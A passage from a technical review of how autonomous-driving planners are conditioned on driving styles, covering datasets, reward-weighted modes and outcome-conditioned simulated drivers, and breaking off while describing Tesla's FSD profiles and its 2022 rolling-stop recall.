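| 0 | 0.47 | 3.76 s | 0.912 | 0.47 | 3.76 s | 0.912 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 3.30 s | 0.926 | 0.27 | 3.21 s | 0.919 |
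| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.23 s | 0.941 | 0.19 | 3.12 s | 0.923 |
| 0.75 | 2.78 | 3.01 s | 0.947 | 0.10 | 3.06 s | 0.916 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.03 s | 0.941 | 0.05 | 2.86 s | 0.903 |

The coefficient works as a control over harshness, which moves in one direction throughout each sweep, and the same holds for the other four styles. But the steps are uneven. The first quarter of the DiffusionDriveV2 range adds only 0.06 to harshness, while the next two quarters together add more than 2.2. A user could move the slider to 0.25, feel almost no difference, and not realise that the headway had shortened by nearly half a second.

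Calling these settings driving styles assumes that they resemble human driving. DiffusionDriveV2's harshness may instead come from how its developers built it. In *DiffusionDriveV2*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a planner trained on human paths and tuned it further by reinforcement learning. They varied its candidate paths with random noise, rewarded the better ones and penalised collisions. They wanted to get away from "conservative and homogeneous" driving, and raised the progress score from 82.2 to 87.5.

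Much of that progress might have come from the selector that makes the final choice of path. When Zou and colleagues gave the older planner the new selector without the new training, its progress rose to 86.8 and its no-collision score fell from 98.2 to 97.2. The new selector made the planner drive more assertively, although the component that generated the paths hadn't changed.

GTRS, by contrast, scores a fixed list of thousands of ready-made paths along with 100 newly generated ones and takes the best, according to *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Being able to fall back on ready-made paths may make a planner less likely to wobble.

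When a path's points are half a second apart, a 10-centimetre error in one point changes the acceleration calculated there by 0.8 metres per second squared, more than three times the human median for peak acceleration. Imprecision in a planner's output could therefore look like a harsh style, and the imitating network could learn it as one. Running each planner's paths through the same smoothing filter before measuring them would show how much of the difference remains.

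### Does a stronger style cost safety?

Zheng and colleagues write that the DiffusionDriveV2 style achieves strong expression "at no cost to safety", and their results on NAVSIM's own measures support this. At full strength, this harsh style raises the no-collision score from 98.8 to 99.5 and the time-to-collision score from 96.3 to 98.1. The claim doesn't extend to the smooth GTRS style, which is less safe than the harsh one by both measures. At full strength, it lowers the no-collision score to 97.5, which more than doubles the points lost to collisions, and the time-to-collision score to 93.6.

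The selector may help to explain this strange result. It predicts the other vehicles' movements by assuming that they keep a constant speed, then ranks the 16 candidates in much the same way as the benchmark later scores the winner. Its predictions may be wrong, but it still favors the kind of driving that the benchmark rewards. *NAVSIM* notes that PDMS takes its name from a rule-based planner that ranks its own paths with this scoring function.

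The selector has a large influence on the score. The base planner scores 0.883 with 4 candidates per scene and 0.912 with 16. That gain of 0.029 equals the gain from adding the DiffusionDriveV2 style at full strength. A harsher style might produce more varied candidates, giving the selector better options. If so, the higher score would reflect the benefit of choosing among varied paths, not the safety of assertive driving. Reporting results for a randomly chosen candidate would separate the two effects.

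The mixed styles also suggest that harshness isn't what raises PDMS. At half strength, the blend of DiffusionDriveV2 and GTRS has a harshness of 0.91 and a PDMS of 0.952. At full strength, its harshness is almost three times as high, but its PDMS is only 0.954.

PDMS can also miss a real deterioration. The full DiffusionDriveV2 style has a median forward jerk of 4.12 metres per second cubed, about 14 times the human figure, yet its comfort score is still 100 because that score only checks whether a path stays within fixed limits. The style also shortens the median time-to-collision from 4.37 seconds to 3.30, but the time-to-collision score improves because fewer paths fall below the benchmark's threshold. The car has fewer severe conflicts in the simulation but a smaller margin in the typical scene, and only the first change affects PDMS.

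That smaller margin matters most if another road user does something unexpected. NAVSIM can't test this properly because its traffic never reacts to the car. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the test scenes are open roads with little interaction, and say that settling the question of proximity would require busier scenes and traffic that reacts.

Some evidence points the other way. In a separate experiment, *NAVSIM* replaced the recorded traffic with simulated vehicles that responded to the car, and PDMS tracked the results of longer simulations about as well as before. The benchmark's rankings are therefore not just a product of frozen traffic. *PersonaDrive* also found that the overall driving scores of its three styles stayed within 2.4% of each other over whole simulated routes, so a bolder setting doesn't have to make a car drive badly. But these scores measure how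 the tested car drives, and they could still leave out a cyclist who had to brake for it.

A simulator with reactive traffic may also favor some driving styles over others. Wang and colleagues compared eight planners, of which one called SafeDrive had the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision scores. It ranked third on PDMS but fifth in the reactive simulator, which they attribute to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. A developer tuning for that simulator's score would have a reason to make the planner more assertive.

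The size of an effect can also depend on the test. *DriveMind* (2026) added a component that tracks what other road users might do. This raised PDMS from 78.2 to 81.0, but the improvements were much larger in the reactive simulator, where a hasty decision affects everything that follows. A small drop in NAVSIM's no-collision score could also become a larger problem over a whole journey, although nobody has tested these six styles that way.

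### Smooth driving with shorter gaps

Zheng and colleagues describe GTRS's effect as making the driving more conservative. The measurements of speed and distance point the other way:

| | Human | Base planner | DiffusionDriveV2 style | GTRS style | GTRS itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 4.62 | 4.61 | 4.85 | 5.00 | 4.44 |
| Peak acceleration (m/s²) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 2.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
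| Shortest headway (s) | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.03 | 2.86 | 4.03 |
| Shortest time-to-collision (s) | 4.39 | 4.37 | 3.30 | 3.04 | 4.66 |
| Proximity score | 0 | 0.07 | 2.23 | 2.86 | −1.70 |

The GTRS style accelerates as gently as the human drivers, but it is faster than the DiffusionDriveV2 style and follows more closely. Its headway of 2.86 seconds is the shortest of all six styles at full strength. Its median distance to the vehicle ahead is 10.9 metres, compared with 12.9 for the human drivers. A passenger who chose this setting for its caution would get less room than on the harshest setting, although the car wouldn't be tailgating.

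GTRS itself keeps more distance than the human, so the base planner didn't learn the shorter gaps by copying GTRS faithfully. All six original planners have negative proximity scores, and all six imitations have positive ones. Most of the change appears by an α of 0.25, where every style has a headway between 3.21 and 3.32 seconds, down from 3.76 for the base planner. The gaps shrink with smooth and harsh styles alike, so the cause is probably something in the shared procedure and not in any particular planner. Zheng and colleagues could check by training a seventh set of weight changes on the base planner's own paths. If the gaps still shrank, the imitation process would be responsible.

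The authors call the proximity axis preliminary and leave open whether a style setting can control it independently. Their caution is reasonable because the reference drivers keep such similar distances. But the shorter headways are measured in seconds and don't depend on how the proximity score is scaled.

Smoothness and distance from others are therefore separate dimensions, and a single slider can conflate them. Someone can ease up to another car's bumper, or accelerate briskly and still leave a long gap. Liu and colleagues' slider places both drivers on one line from cautious to aggressive, because its scoring rule adds throttle and closeness together. A car could offer separate controls for smoothness and following distance. Passengers can feel harsh braking and ask for less of it, but they may feel comfortable with a shorter gap until the car ahead stops.

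## DriveDNA and Person2Drive: labelling by driver instead of by style

A dataset can also label drives by driver instead of by style, and a network can then learn what distinguishes each person's driving. This avoids the main weakness of the three-way labels, because nobody has to decide what counts as aggressive. But driver labels are only useful if each person's way of driving is consistent over time.

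### Do people have a stable driving style?

Simulators are good for comparing drivers, because everyone can drive the same road in similar traffic. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people each drive a simulated motorway four times, with a different share of automated trucks each time. Differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the main outcomes. People kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, but this difference was much smaller than the differences between drivers. Each person typically finished all four drives within 46 minutes, though, so the experiment doesn't show that people drive the same way from month to month.

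*Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors* (2024) describes a similar test on recorded traffic, which involved fitting a standard car-following formula separately to each half of a driver's trajectory. The fitted values differed less between the two halves than between drivers, especially on longer trajectories. However, both halves come from one car on one trip, so the similarity may not be due to the driver alone.

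Other simulator studies found that many people change style while driving. In *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment* (2019), 13 of 23 participants kept one style throughout, eight switched between moderate and either aggressive or conservative, and two switched between aggressive and conservative. *Identification of dynamic driving styles based on behavioral primitives* (2026) followed 17 drivers through a single trip. Most were cautious at the start and end and more aggressive in the middle.

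These findings are consistent if style is relative to other drivers. Someone can slow down in town and speed up on the motorway, like everyone else, and still drive faster than most people in both places. A fair test has to compare drivers in similar conditions, which is hard with ordinary driving because people mostly drive their own cars on their usual roads.

### DriveDNA: ordinary driving by 465 people

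*DriveDNA*, a dataset and set of tests from July 2026, addresses this difficulty. It covers 465 drivers, 115 vehicle models and 975 hours of human driving. Each driver had a dashcam-like device on the windscreen running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and the research team removed all driving in which the assistance was active. The dataset contains forward video and readings, taken ten times a second, such as speed, path, steering and the gap ahead. The median driver contributed about 20 minutes in motion, while the ten drivers who contributed the most supplied 39% of the total.

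The team defines driving style as the stable, driver-specific patterns in how a vehicle moves under comparable conditions. The definition refers to the vehicle's motion because the same turn of the steering wheel moves two cars differently. A classifier could guess the vehicle model 2.3 times as often as chance from steering-wheel angles, but no better than chance from the curvature of the car's path.

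The three tasks are recognising a driver, recognising a driver when conditions are equal, and predicting what a driver will do next. In the first task, a network receives five minutes of driving by someone it never trained on and has to pick out that person's other drives. It is scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen true match higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

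Classical descriptors (hand-designed statistics of motion, gaps and lane position) scored 0.707. A network trained to place one-minute windows by the same driver close together, and windows by different drivers far apart, scored 0.935. It ranked the correct driver first 44% of the time, about 33 times the rate of guessing.

A network could do this by recognising the car or the commute. For the matched comparison, the team therefore sorted the windows into cells by vehicle model, scenario (one of six, such as curves or stop-and-go traffic), speed band and, for car-following, headway band. One cell might hold windows from Toyota RAV4s following another vehicle at 20 to 30 metres per second with a headway of 1.2 to 2 seconds. The team then drew 14,868 pairs of windows from these cells, half from one person on two separate drives and half from two different people.

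| AUROC on unseen drivers | No matching | Same vehicle model | Matched conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical descriptors | 0.707 | – | 0.550 |
| Learned from vehicle signals | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.811 |
| Learned from video alone | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.675 |

When conditions are matched, the descriptors do little better than guessing, while the network that uses vehicle signals still scores 0.811, down from 0.935 in plain recognition. Part of that drop may be because each matched comparison uses one minute of the person's driving instead of the five used in plain recognition.

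Matching also removes some of what most people would call style. A habitual tailgater's following windows all go into the short-headway cells, where she is compared only with people who are also following closely at that moment. The 0.811 therefore measures the differences that remain after matching on speed and distance, such as how someone steers through a bend or eases off the pedal. It's real evidence of individual differences, but a passenger choosing a driving mode may care more about speed and distance.

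### Recognising the road instead of the driver

The video results show how recognition can mislead. A network that uses only the forward camera recognises drivers slightly better than one that uses the vehicle's signals. When every candidate drives the same model of car, the vehicle-signal network gets worse because it can no longer use differences in how models handle, while the video network gets better. People drive the same routes repeatedly, so a network that recognises a street can often identify the driver. When the compared windows share similar conditions, the video network's score falls by 0.262, the largest drop of any method the team tested.

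The team measured this leakage by testing how well the route or vehicle could be predicted from a network's internal representation. For video, accuracy was 347 times chance for the route and 64 times for the vehicle. With 1,000 equally common routes, 347 times chance would mean identifying the right one 34.7% of the time. Vehicle signals also leak this information, at 197 times chance for the route and 56 times for the vehicle, presumably because bends, junctions and speed limits all affect a car's motion. The vehicle figure depends heavily on the test, and was only 2.6 times chance in another probe of the learned motion representation.

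The matched comparison doesn't control for the route or the individual car. Two windows by the same driver come from different drives, but those could be commutes along the same road, and most people in the dataset appear in only one car. The team could test the effect of the car for just seven drivers, by learning a person's driving in one vehicle and looking for it in another. AUROC was 0.750 across vehicles and 0.816 within one. Some of what identifies a driver seems to carry over between vehicles, though with only seven people the cross-vehicle figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.86.

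The network also appears to rely heavily on the driver's steering and pedal inputs, which the definition of style had set aside in favour of the vehicle's motion. When the team blanked out the steering inputs at test time, AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.856, and blanking out the pedals had nearly the same effect. Removing speed and acceleration lowered it by only 0.013. Some signals overlap, so these figures don't cleanly separate each one's contribution.

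### Does knowing the driver help to predict the driving?

For a driving policy, reproducing how people drive matters more than recognising them, and the *DriveDNA* dataset page distinguishes between the two. In *DriveDNA*'s prediction task, a network receives five seconds of driving and predicts acceleration and path curvature over the next one to five seconds. Adding a summary of the person's other driving reduced the error by 0.4% to 1.4%, but supplying the representation that was best at recognising drivers raised the error by 0.2%.

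Drivers may differ more than the small gain suggests. The five seconds of history already include the person's current speed and following distance, so the summary can only add what isn't visible there. Most moments of driving also leave little choice, so an average over all moments could hide a large difference at the few junctions where one person goes and another waits. Still, a developer who trained a policy on these data with a driver label should expect the label to make very little difference most of the time.

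The formula from the first section points to a further problem with labelling natural driving by driver. Suppose only one person in the dataset drives past a certain school. Every path past it carries her label, so the label cancels out and has no effect there. A network can learn what is distinctive about her driving only on roads she shares with other drivers, or on roads the network treats as similar to theirs.

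### Person2Drive: 50 people on the same four routes

A simulator can put everyone on the same road in the same car. *Person2Drive*, which first appeared in February 2026, contains 55 hours of driving by 50 people in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each person repeatedly drove four routes of about a kilometre, using a steering wheel and pedals. *Driving with A Thousand Faces* (Dong, Li et al., 2026) treats every driver as a separate style.

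They describe driving with ten numbers, which they selected from a longer list because drivers differed most on them. The list includes time-to-collision, lane changes per kilometre and acceleration. They rescale each number within its scenario, so that a fast road doesn't look like a fast driver. To compare two sets of drives, they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two clouds of points:

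MMD² = average closeness within set A + average closeness within set B − 2 × average closeness between A and B

Closeness is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two sets are alike, the terms cancel and MMD is 0. The similarity score turns this distance upside down:

similarity = 1 / (1 + MMD)

Drives by the same person score 0.941 on average and drives by different people score 0.681, which correspond to distances of about 0.06 and 0.47. The lowest possible score is about 0.41, not 0, because MMD can't exceed the square root of 2 when closeness lies between 0 and 1. The separation between people also results partly from how the measures were selected, because the group chose the ten numbers on which its own drivers differed most.

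A change of road can matter as much as a change of driver. Dong's group compared the same people across four scenes and found similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 within a scene, but only 0.60 to 0.73 between scenes. Some drop is natural because different roads call for different driving, but an hour on four routes still gives little basis for predicting how someone would drive on a fifth.

### Copying one driver

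To imitate a particular person, Dong and colleagues work in three stages:

1. They train DiffusionDrive, one of the planners in the StyleDrive experiments, on simulated driving that came from software and not from people.
2. They train a small network to convert a path, together with a top-down view of the scene, into the ten style numbers. This gives the next stage a signal to train against.
3. They adjust the planner on one person's drives, so that the style numbers of its planned paths move towards that person's own.

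The last stage changes only the path-prediction head, the final part of the network, and leaves perception unchanged. Each person gets a separate head, so choosing a driver means loading different weights rather than changing a label.

The effect on style is small. Averaged over two routes, the planner's similarity to the driver rose from 0.6652 to 0.6800. It rose for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other, so the direction is fairly clear. But a person's repeat drives score 0.941, so the adjustment closed only about 5% of the gap. Another participant would score 0.681, about the same as the personalised planner. Ordinary fine-tuning on the person's drives, without the style network, produced most of the increase, reaching 0.6760.

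Dong and colleagues also tuned three planners on aggressive, normal and conservative drives, and these scored between 0.61 and 0.62. They take this as evidence against coarse categories, but the evidence is weak. All three scored below the untuned planner, so something other than coarseness probably lowered their scores.

Driving ability improved more than style did. The driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 58.22 to 70.13, while the success rate fell from 98.9% to 98.4%. On Bench2Drive, a harder set of simulated scenarios, the score rose by only 0.78 points and the success rate rose from 13.27% to 15.45%. Much of the larger gain in driving score may come from practice on Person2Drive's own routes.

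A safety rule also contributed to the near-perfect success rate. According to an earlier account of the experiments, the rule braked the car whenever time-to-collision fell below 1.5 seconds or the vehicle ahead was less than 6 metres away. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions suppress individual style. With the rule in place, the car could hardly imitate a driver who likes to stop 4 metres behind the car in front.

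A single network can also serve many drivers. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people answer a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual trips, and then drive 20 scenarios in CARLA. Their system learns to turn each person's answers into an embedding that matches that person's driving. The policy takes this embedding as an input, so a new driver only needs to fill in the questionnaire.

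To test it, they grouped the drivers into clusters and checked whether the generated driving fell into the right person's cluster. It did 92% of the time for each of two people in the training data and 83% of the time for each of two newcomers. Matching a cluster is much easier than matching an individual. For a newcomer, the car can only imitate people who gave similar answers to the questionnaire. Since the questionnaire covers demographics, the result could be little more than a stereotype.

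### Natural driving or a simulator?

Driving at a desk with a steering wheel doesn't have the consequences of driving on a real road. Chen and colleagues review evidence that people brake less hard, respond more slowly and react less to closing speed in simulators than on the road, although one study found no significant difference in the headways they chose. They consider simulator-based models most defensible for relative comparisons. On that view, *Person2Drive* can show that one participant follows more closely than another, but a developer shouldn't copy the following distances into a car.

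The simulator data are still better structured for training a policy. All 50 people drove the same routes, so the network can compare what different drivers did at each point, which is impossible at a place that only one driver ever passes. *DriveDNA* is better suited to testing whether a difference lasts over months and appears on unfamiliar roads, provided the analysis controls for the route as well as the vehicle model. It also has a companion set in which 14 people drove the same vehicle, which removes the differences between cars, although 14 is a small sample.

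### What a driver's identity leaves out

Labels such as "driver 212" and "driver 213" don't indicate which driver is more assertive; someone has to measure both. A company that wanted to sell an assertive mode would therefore still have to choose measures and thresholds, which StyleDrive includes in its labelling rules from the start.

Unsafe habits, such as late braking and wandering within a lane, can identify a driver as well as good habits can, and a policy that copies the driver faithfully will copy the unsafe habits too. The *Drive My Way* results hint at this. In overtaking scenarios with no style instruction, the policy's driving score was 80.6 with the profile of the fastest of four drivers, and more than 97 with each of the other three.

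Wang's group treats long-term driving habits as a guide to what users want, but people may not always want a car to drive as they do. Someone who follows closely because she is late for work might not want the car to do the same on a Sunday. In a study by Dong and colleagues, 76% of 50 participants preferred the personalised planner to the original on one route and 72% on the other. But the personalised planner also had a much higher driving score, so participants may have preferred it because it drove better. Whether people want a car that drives as they do should be tested on passengers.

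## Crisp-Drive and CtRL-Sim: conditioning on rewards and outcomes

A style setting can represent a trade-off, such as how much avoiding a collision matters relative to reaching the destination, or an outcome, such as a drive without a crash, rather than describe how someone drives. Labelers then don't have to judge whether a clip looks aggressive, but someone has to decide how heavily to penalize a crash.

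### Crisp-Drive: a style as a set of prices

Crisp-Drive learns by reinforcement learning, gaining and losing points as it drives. Han and colleagues have published two versions of the work. The earlier one, *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), called the system StyleDrive, although it is a different project from Hao's dataset. It sets out the reward in detail, including these two terms:

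collision penalty = −collision weight × the car's speed at impact

waypoint reward = waypoint weight × number of route checkpoints passed

The car also earns points for reaching the destination and for moving smoothly at a target speed. It loses points for taking time and for straying more than half a metre from the centre of the lane.

The policy receives four of the weights as input: those for collisions, lane deviation, waypoints and the destination. Training varies them, so a single network learns to drive under different weightings. The Conservative mode has high weights on collisions and lane deviation and low weights on waypoints and the destination. The Aggressive mode has the opposite, and the Moderate mode lies in between.

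The policy first trains inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. It then trains in the CARLA simulator in groups of six runs with the same weights. A run counts as good if it earns more than its group's average, so Aggressive runs are compared only with other Aggressive runs.

To see how a weight changes a decision, suppose a car can take a gap at a junction or wait for the next one. Taking the gap is worth 1 point and carries a 1% chance of a crash at 5 metres per second. All the numbers in this example, including the weights, are invented.

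| Collision weight | Expected penalty for going | Gain from going | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 × 40 × 5 = 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 10 | 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5 | 1 | Go |

The gap is equally dangerous in both rows. With a weight of 40, the car takes gaps with a crash risk of up to 0.5%, and with a weight of 10 it takes gaps with a risk of up to 2%. The two settings lead to different choices only when the risk is between those limits, which may be true of only a small share of gaps. But a car that took a hundred gaps with a 1% risk would have a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

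### The weights behind the modes

The earlier version lists three values for each weight. It doesn't assign them to the modes one by one, but its descriptions of the modes imply this arrangement:

| Weight | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Lane deviation | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0.00025 |
| Destination | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Waypoint | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

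The collision weight falls by only two-thirds from Conservative to Aggressive, but the policy's behaviour depends on how the penalty compares with the rewards available. In Conservative mode, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is 30 points, 20 times the reward for reaching the destination. In Aggressive mode, the penalty is 10 points, slightly less than the 10.5-point reward for reaching the destination. Relative to that reward, the penalty is 21 times smaller than in Conservative mode. A crash may also stop the car from arriving, which gives even the Aggressive policy a further reason to avoid one.

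The penalty for lane deviation changes the most between modes, by a factor of 100. Driving 1.5 metres off centre for 100 steps loses 2.5 points in Conservative mode and 0.025 in Aggressive. A car has to leave its lane to overtake, but a passenger who takes "aggressive" to mean brisk acceleration might not expect lane keeping to matter so little. The weights on smoothness and time are the same in every mode.

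The reward's collision penalty depends on the car's own speed and not on what it hits, so hitting a pedestrian is penalized the same as hitting a van at that speed. No term rewards a longer headway, so training encourages even the Conservative policy to keep its distance only if following closely leads to crashes.

### What Crisp-Drive's modes do

On Bench2Drive's 220 short routes, Crisp-Drive has a driving score of 84.12 and a success rate of 63.21%. The earlier version reported 88.44 and 66.82%. The skill scores published with the newer result match those of the Moderate mode, so the newer driving score and success rate probably describe Moderate driving. Han and colleagues do not report these two figures separately for each mode.

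They report that Aggressive is better at merging and overtaking but worse at emergency braking and giving way, as its weights would suggest. In 60 real-vehicle trials per mode, Aggressive had five collisions (8.3%), while Conservative and Moderate had one each (1.7%). These numbers are small, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about one time in five even if Aggressive and Moderate were equally safe. The earlier version's tests used an automated guided vehicle, not a passenger car, so the rates are weak evidence about crashes on public roads.

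Training on several sets of weights also seems to improve driving in general. In the earlier version, it raised the driving score to 88.44, from 74.21 with one set. The paths also varied more between modes, with a diversity score of 0.524 against 0.193. The single-style policy had no styles to switch between, so its diversity score presumably reflects ordinary variation between runs, which perhaps also accounts for a third of the multi-style policy's diversity.

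In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to create simulated traffic. They give each car ten numbers, mostly reward weights, and draw new ones for every training episode. After training, they pick three sets of numbers to represent aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and test other planners in traffic with these drivers.

All five planners did better in aggressive traffic than in cautious traffic. In 1,000 busy scenes, the group's own planner scored 63.97 among aggressive cars and 47.60 among cautious ones. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The most likely explanation is that cautious cars got in the way. But pedestrians and cyclists in this simulator follow their recorded paths whatever the cars do, so the scores don't measure how either kind of traffic would affect them.

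### CtRL-Sim: asking for an outcome

An older approach labels recorded driving with what happened next. *CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) uses it to build simulated drivers for testing self-driving cars, where dangerous drivers can be useful. The method replays recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a physics simulator and gives each vehicle separate rewards for reaching its recorded destination, keeping clear of other vehicles and keeping clear of the road edge. It then labels each moment with the return, which is the total reward the vehicle collects from then on.

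At run time, the network works in three steps:

1. It predicts how likely each possible return is in the current scene.
2. A number called the tilt changes those odds.
3. The network draws a return from the new odds and chooses an action that fits it.

The second step multiplies each probability by an exponential and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability of a return ∝ predicted probability × e^(tilt × return)

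With a tilt of zero, the policy imitates the recorded traffic. Positive tilts favour high returns and negative tilts favour low ones. Each of the three rewards has its own tilt, so a tester can ask for a driver who stays on the road but hits other cars.

Asking for a good outcome, however, is a weak instruction. At the earlier junction, 20% of drivers go and 80% wait. If going leads to a crash 1% of the time and waiting never does, the driver went in 19.8% of the crash-free drives. A perfect learner asked for a crash-free drive would therefore go 19.8% of the time instead of 20%, because nearly all the drivers who went avoided a crash. If asked for a crash, it would go every time. With Crisp-Drive's weights, by contrast, a large enough penalty can make the car wait even if 99 of every 100 attempts succeed.

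Asking for safety also had small effects. A tilt of +10 on all three rewards lowered the collision rate from 5.8% to 5.3% and the rate of hitting the road edge from 11.8% to 11.0%. Some collisions in the labels may not reflect dangerous driving. When Rowe and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator, 2.8% of the vehicles collided, probably because small errors in the replay pushed them into each other.

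The return for keeping clear of vehicles also mixes safety with traffic density. Each step of a collision subtracts 10 points, and every step adds up to 1 point for distance from the nearest vehicle, reaching the full point at 15 metres. Over eight seconds, or 80 steps, a car in a queue with its neighbour 3 metres away earns 16 points, while one on an empty road earns 80. A careful driver in a queue can therefore get a lower return than someone who briefly clips another car on a quiet road. The network can allow for the present traffic, which is part of its input, but not for traffic that arrives later.

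### From outcomes to advantages

A more recent robotics method labels individual actions by whether they improved the robot's prospects. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first train a separate network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the robot finishes its task. An action's advantage is how much better or worse the next few steps went than the value function had predicted, counting its new prediction at the end of those steps. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. At run time, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive".

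This can reduce the problem of luck. If a driver pulls into a bad gap, a good value function lowers its prediction at once, and the action gets a negative label even if no crash follows. But the value function must be trained on enough bad outcomes to detect the danger. Amin and colleagues obtain them by letting the robot try its tasks and fail, which is much easier to do when the task is laundry than when it is driving in traffic.

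On some of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full training method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from the whole procedure, including new practice and human corrections, so they don't isolate the label's effect. *ExToken* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the process, using each improved policy to collect the next round of experience.

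An advantage label also involves a trade-off between speed and avoiding failure. Amin and colleagues' reward subtracts 1 point for each step and a large fixed amount for a failure, so someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one failure. A driving company that used such labels would face the same choice as Han and colleagues, even if it offered users no style setting.

### Compared with labels from human driving

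*PersonaDrive* collected its aggressive drives by instructing human drivers to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles, and go as fast as possible without crashing. A policy that imitates them learns those habits whether or not they save time. With Crisp-Drive's Aggressive weights, a policy will tailgate only if that increases its reward, but it may also increase its reward in ways no human driver would.

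Reward weights are easier to inspect than StyleDrive's labels, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate what the designer asked for. They also make it harder to describe a mode as merely a style. Crisp-Drive defines "Aggressive" partly by a lower penalty for collisions, and whether a company may offer such a mode is a legal and moral question as well as a technical one. The mode still needs testing, because two policies trained with the same weights can crash at different rates if one has better perception or more practice.

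A developer could make a faster mode without this discount by keeping the collision weight high, raising the target speed within the legal limit and leaving the progress weights unchanged. The car would drive faster on an open road but still wait at the risky gap. Han and colleagues change the safety and progress weights together, so we can't tell from their results how much of the Aggressive mode's better merging and overtaking depends on accepting more risk.

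### Requests that training rarely covered

A user can ask for something that the network has hardly ever seen. CtRL-Sim shows what can happen, because crashes are rare in recorded traffic. Rowe and colleagues put one of their simulated drivers on a collision course with a planner in 1,000 scenes, and then repeated the test after further training on 3,577 staged scenarios, about 60% of which contained a collision:

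| Training of the simulated driver | Tilt | Collisions with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | +10 | 8.7% |
| Recorded traffic | −10 | 10.0% |
| With staged scenarios added | +50 | 12.8% |
| With staged scenarios added | +10 | 18.5% |
| With staged scenarios added | −10 | 33.8% |

Before the extra training, asking for bad driving had almost no effect. The network could predict that low returns were possible, but it had few examples of the actions that lead to them. Adding staged examples made the control work, but it also raised the collision rate at the same "good" setting of +10 from 8.7% to 18.5%, and even a tilt of +50 didn't bring it back down. Rowe and colleagues write that the driver largely keeps its ability to drive well, which seems too favorable given these figures. A company that added reckless driving to its data to improve an assertive mode would need to check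 that its cautious mode hadn't become worse.

A requested return can also be impossible in a particular scene. For example, a car in a queue can't get the same return as a car on an empty road. The Decision Transformer, an earlier design that Rowe and colleagues tested for comparison, aims for a fixed return. When they asked it for the highest return in the dataset, it reached its goal in 63.3% of cases, compared with 72.9% for CtRL-Sim with a positive tilt, and had the same collision rate. CtRL-Sim avoids this problem by predicting which returns are plausible and changing only the odds among them.

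Amin and colleagues describe a related danger in guidance, a technique that exaggerates the effect of a label. Guidance takes an action's probability without the label and multiplies it by a power of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the label. At the junction from the first section, choosing "aggressive" raised the chance of going from 20% to 69%. A guidance power of 2 would raise it to 95%, which is more often than the drivers labelled aggressive went. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push a robot to the extremes of its training data and cause "aggressive behavior", meaning abrupt movement rather than a driving style. They prefer to control the effect by adjusting the threshold for a positive label.

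When a policy is conditioned on reward weights, the developer decides which requests are rare in training, because a simulator can generate practice for any set of weights, whereas a recorded dataset contains only the crashes that happened. Distelzweig and colleagues describe their cars' behaviour only for weights within the range used in training. Doubling the collision weight to a value outside that range is not guaranteed to make the car more careful, because the network was never trained on such a value.

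A policy may never have trained on a particular combination of weights, even if it has trained on each value in it. The earlier version of Crisp-Drive has four weights with three possible values each, which allows 81 combinations, but it trained on only three of them. A user with a separate slider for each weight could choose strict lane-keeping with a low collision weight, which the policy might never have practised. The newer version draws weights from a continuous range, which should help with intermediate settings. The simplest protection is to offer only settings that the developer has trained and tested, which in practice means a few named modes.

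## Tesla's Chill, Average and Assertive profiles and the 2022 recall

In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a supervised driver-assistance system that some of its customers were testing on public roads. This version let them choose between three modes, called Chill, Average and Assertive. Three months later, Tesla agreed to a recall because the car could roll past a stop sign in two of those modes.

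### What Tesla told drivers

According to Tesla's list, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes*, the profiles control rolling stops (slowing down at a stop sign without halting), leaving passing lanes, speed-based lane changes (to get past slower traffic), following distance and "yellow light headway". The notes don't define yellow light headway, which presumably affects how readily the car drives through a yellow light. Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) describes an owner's video in which the car entered a junction on yellow in Assertive but stopped in the other two modes.

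The car also displayed a short description of each profile. Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, quotes all three, and they amount to this (a dash means that the description doesn't mention the behaviour):

| Profile | Following distance | Speed-based lane changes | Passing lanes | Rolling stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | Larger | Fewer | – | – |
| Average | Medium | – | – | Possible |
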